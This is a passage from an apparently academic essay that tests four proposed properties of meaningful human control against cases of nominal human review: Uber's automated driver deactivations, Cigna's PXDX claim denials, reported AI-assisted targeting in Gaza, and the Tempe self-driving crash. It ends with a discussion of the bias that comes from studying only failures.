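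Uber said that its Operational Risk team had decided to close the drivers' accounts, and the district court accepted this in March 2021 (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. It held that the team's reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers, and so the decisions counted as solely automated. The court reached this result for three of the four drivers and found too little evidence for the fourth (BDK Advokati, *Uber judgment*).

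According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the reviewers worked in Krakow, and Uber did not show that they had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. This limited what the reviewers could know. For example, if the software flags a driver for taking unusually long routes, a reviewer who looks only at the trip data will see the same long routes. She would have to ask the driver to learn that a bridge had closed.

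The reviewers' job title was not enough to establish whether they had control. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), the legal scholar Metikoš cites European guidelines under which a human intervention counts only if it comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. This requirement is close to Property 3. Uber's reviews also fell short on Property 2, because they did not add the driver's side, and on Property 4, because Uber could not show what its staff had contributed.

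The court ordered Uber to disclose the main factors behind the decisions and the weight of each, and rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had given a third driver a sufficient explanation but had still not properly explained the decisions to two others (Silicon Republic, *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*). The penalty grew by €4,000 a day and reached €584,000 (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*).

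Under the ruling, this right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions, so a company can avoid the duty to explain by adding a reviewer whose involvement looks genuine. Metikoš would extend the right to decisions that a person formally makes but in which an algorithm plays a crucial part, as the Austrian regulator did in 2020. His reading is better for meaningful human control because it removes an incentive to make control nominal.

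In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824.99 million for suspending drivers suspected of fraud and for suspending or permanently removing drivers with low customer ratings. The regulator said no human had reviewed these decisions. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber said it would appeal, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company denies permanently removing drivers without human review and says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions*.

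The fine and the 2023 ruling therefore concern different failures. In the ruling, people took part but added almost nothing. In the regulator's account, there was no operator, so there was not even nominal human control. In both cases, the authorities held the company responsible, because data protection law places its duties on the organisation that decides how to use people's data. In Tempe, by contrast, only the operator received criminal punishment.

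### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, uses a program called PXDX to check whether a patient's diagnosis is one that Cigna accepts for the test or treatment billed. If it is not, the program marks the claim for denial. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so a Cigna doctor signs the denial.

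ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that period. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one doctor recalled signing 50 in about ten seconds.

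At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. A later ProPublica article, republished by the doctors' organisation PNHP, reported that Cigna's target for a different kind of review, approving expensive treatment in advance, was four minutes. At that pace, the denials would have taken 20,000 hours, the work of nearly 60 full-time doctors for two months. Some of Cigna's doctors objected that even four minutes was too short to do the job well. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the development of PXDX, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more doctors.

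Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that a denial does not prevent care because the review takes place after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. Muney said the system identified care that was unnecessary or even harmful.

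The main reason to involve a doctor is to find the patients who are exceptions, and a doctor who has not opened the file cannot do that. The signature met a formal requirement without adding medical judgement, so Properties 2 and 3 both failed. The number of wrong denials cannot be inferred from the speed of the reviews, because a good list could be right about most claims.

Cigna had an explicit rule about which claims to deny, but it weighed some of the relevant reasons badly. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its staff estimated that this would cause more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. They also expected "a negative customer experience" and higher costs for patients, but Cigna added the test. An insurer may reasonably refuse to pay for unnecessary tests, but Property 1 also requires it to consider patients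 who need the test for an unlisted reason, and the program made no provision for them.

The backward link was partly present, since every denial carried a doctor's name and Cigna counted each doctor's denials every month. But the signature did not lead patients to the people who wrote the list, and a doctor who signs 50 denials at once can hardly consider her responsibility for each.

Two patients, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. They say that Cigna fails to give claims the thorough, fair and objective review that state rules require, according to The Hospitalist. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable". In March 2025 a judge allowed part of the case to continue because some of the allegations, if true, could support a legal claim. The patients want to hold the company responsible, not the doctors who signed.

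### Targets proposed by software in Gaza

The evidence on military targeting is weaker, because armies keep their records secret and most witnesses speak anonymously. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI in the war in Gaza. They said the Lavender system rated how likely people were to belong to armed groups, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

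According to these officers, the army first checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent correct. It then allowed staff to adopt Lavender's recommendations without examining the intelligence behind them. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women.

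If these accounts are accurate, the check could catch a mistake only when the person listed was a woman. It would have missed a male civil defence worker whose communication pattern resembled a militant's. If a tenth of the 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. This figure does not show how many people died through such mistakes, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

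The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described its software as a tool for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the army's own directives. It also rejected the officers' claim that it had permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and said it assesses the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike.

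The two accounts contradict each other about what the software did, but they may both be partly right about the checking, since the army described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. Only records of particular strikes could show how often practice departed from the rules.

American officials have given a similar assurance. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in February 2024 that the United States had used AI to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that a person checks every step that involves AI. We learn from this that a person is present, as we did from Uber's reference to its Operational Risk team, but not how much time the person has or what evidence they examine.

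If the officers' account is accurate, Property 2 failed because the person approving a strike did not know why the software had chosen the target, and Property 3 failed because 20 seconds was too short to find out. Property 1 is harder to judge. A fixed number of permitted civilian deaths would be an explicit limit, but it could still be the wrong one if it ignored who the target was and what the strike would achieve. On Property 4, the approving officer and his commanders may have known that they were responsible, but Abraham's report describes nobody whom the army held to account for a mistaken recommendation.

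### One insurance claim, reviewed three times

Human intervention did eventually correct one of Cigna's denials, and because three different doctors handled the same claim, we can compare the conditions in which they worked. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had pain in his bones. His own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay. ProPublica describes what followed:

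| Review | What the reviewer relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A Cigna doctor signs the PXDX denial | The program's finding that the test did not match the diagnosis | Denied |
| A second Cigna doctor considers the appeal | Records that showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency | Denied |
| An outside doctor reviews the case | The medical record, including the test result and the risk of fractures | Test justified, and Cigna pays |

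The second review failed for a different reason from the first. This doctor referred to van Terheyden's records, so a lack of information does not fully explain the result. According to the denial letter, the test was unnecessary because nobody had previously found a deficiency, but a patient cannot document a deficiency without a test. Time and access to the file could not help a reviewer who applied a standard that ignored the reason for the test.

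The outside doctor satisfied the properties that the others did not. The doctor worked for an independent company, judged the test by the patient's medical needs (Property 1) and understood the patient's condition from the record (Property 2). The review could change the result (Property 3), and its written report gave reasons, so van Terheyden could see how the doctor had reached the decision (Property 4).

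The outside doctor's reasoning has one flaw. The report defended the test partly because it had confirmed the deficiency, which nobody could have known when ordering it. Ordering the test would have been just as reasonable if the result had been negative. The stronger argument is that bone pain gave his doctor good reason to look for a deficiency.

This success was also slow and unusual. The outside review came seven months after the test, and van Terheyden's medical training helped him argue his case. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal after a PXDX denial. At that rate, a second doctor would never review 285,000 of 300,000 denials. The outside review gave a person control over one claim but did not change the program that denied it.

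### Whether each property is necessary

The table summarises the cases. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence above, and those for Gaza assume the officers' disputed account is accurate.

| Case | Property 1: moral limits | Property 2: compatible representations | Property 3: ability and authority | Property 4: links to responsible people | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
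| Tempe | Failed: no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk | Failed: no warning while the software was uncertain | Partly present: full authority, but attention lapsed | Partly present: good records, weak awareness among managers | The operator in criminal court, and Uber through a settlement |
| Uber drivers, 2023 ruling | Unclear | Failed: no evidence that reviewers heard the driver's side | Failed: reviewers added almost nothing | Failed: Uber could not show what people had contributed | Uber |
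| Cigna denials | Failed: an explicit list without exceptions | Failed: doctors did not open the files | Failed: 1.2 seconds per claim | Partly present: a named doctor, but no real consideration | Cigna is the defendant |
| Gaza (disputed) | Doubtful: explicit limits that may have been wrong | Failed: no need to examine the intelligence | Failed: about 20 seconds per target | Unclear | Nobody, in the published account |
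| Outside review of one claim | Present | Present for the patient, absent for the software | Present | Present | Cigna paid the bill |

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues claim that each of the four properties is necessary for meaningful human control. Only a system that is under such control but completely lacks one of the properties could refute this. None of the systems in the four failures was under meaningful human control, so these cases cannot refute the claim, but they would also be compatible with the view that one of the properties makes no difference.

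The outside review is the best candidate for a counterexample to Property 2. The doctor could decide the claim again from the medical record without knowing how PXDX worked, or even that it existed. A person who redoes the whole task can control the result without understanding the machine.

However, this was control over a single result. To control PXDX as a system, someone at Cigna would have to know which patients the list is wrong about and change it. Property 2 therefore seems necessary for supervising a system but not for replacing one of its decisions. For example, an employer could offer rejected applicants a new interview with a recruiter who never sees their scores. This would protect those who ask for one, but the software would keep rejecting others for the same bad reasons.

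Nineteen minutes before the crash, the car alerted Vasquez and she successfully took the wheel. This shows that the operator could respond to an alert, but not that control can survive without Property 1, since the system had no adequate moral operational design domain. Tracking also concerns what a system would do in other situations. If someone had stepped into the road at that moment, the software would have had the same difficulty predicting their path, so the system as a whole still did not respond properly to the presence of pedestrians.

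The cases support property 3 most directly. In the Cigna and Gaza cases, people had formal authority but too little time to use it well. The outside doctor could correct the denial because the doctor was able to study the record and the decision was not yet final. None of the cases shows a person controlling an outcome without the ability and authority to change it, which is expected because control largely consists in being able to change the outcome.

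For Property 4, the answer depends on how tracing is defined. A clinic's only doctor might understand her diagnostic software, accept responsibility for it and correct its mistakes, but keep no records. She may have meaningful human control on the 2018 account, but not on the 2022 account, because without records she lacks the backward link. Evidence from crashes and court cases cannot settle which definition is better, but the Tempe crash shows that good records alone do not create control.

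When a system seems to be under meaningful human control without one of the four properties, defenders of the account should not automatically reply that the control was not really meaningful. That would make the properties necessary by definition and remove any reason to test whether they are. Evaluators could avoid this by judging whether a system meets the tracking and tracing conditions before checking which properties it has.

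### The limits of judging from failures

We know about these cases because something went wrong, which affects what we can infer from them. Suppose that 1,000 organisations use automated decisions, and that 900 of them give their reviewers too little time. If 10 per cent of the organisations in each group have a scandal, there will be 90 scandals among the 900 and 10 among the other 100. Someone who studied only the scandals would find hurried reviewers in 90 per cent of them and might blame the lack of time, although it made no difference.

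Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber's cars had driven the route, a loop of about 11 miles, around 50,000 times, and Vasquez, the operator, had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. On many of these trips the software had the same flaws, and those since the previous autumn usually had only one operator, yet none of them ended in a death. Counting the crash, the route had one death in about 560,000 miles. This rate is a poor estimate of the danger because the route was chosen for the calculation on the basis of the crash, and Uber also tested on four other routes in the area and in four other cities.

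The other cases come from unusually visible complaints. The London drivers had a union's support, van Terheyden was a doctor, and the officers who spoke to Abraham chose to come forward. People who accept a wrongful denial or never learn why they lost their work leave little evidence. The known cases may therefore exaggerate how often control fails if most systems work well, or understate it if most victims stay silent.

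Knowing the outcome also makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were. After Herzberg's death, the decision to use one operator per car seems an obvious mistake, but the managers who made it had a tablet that simplified the work. Uber had caught 18 operators using phones before the crash, and that knowledge is better evidence against the company.

Detailed cases can still show causes that a count would miss. Volvo's simulations suggest that its own braking system would probably have saved Herzberg, and the three reviews of van Terheyden's claim show that the result changed when a doctor applied a different standard to the same patient. To measure how much each property matters in general, researchers would need to pick systems before anything had gone wrong, score them for the four properties, and compare how often those with and without each property harmed people or corrected their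 own mistakes.
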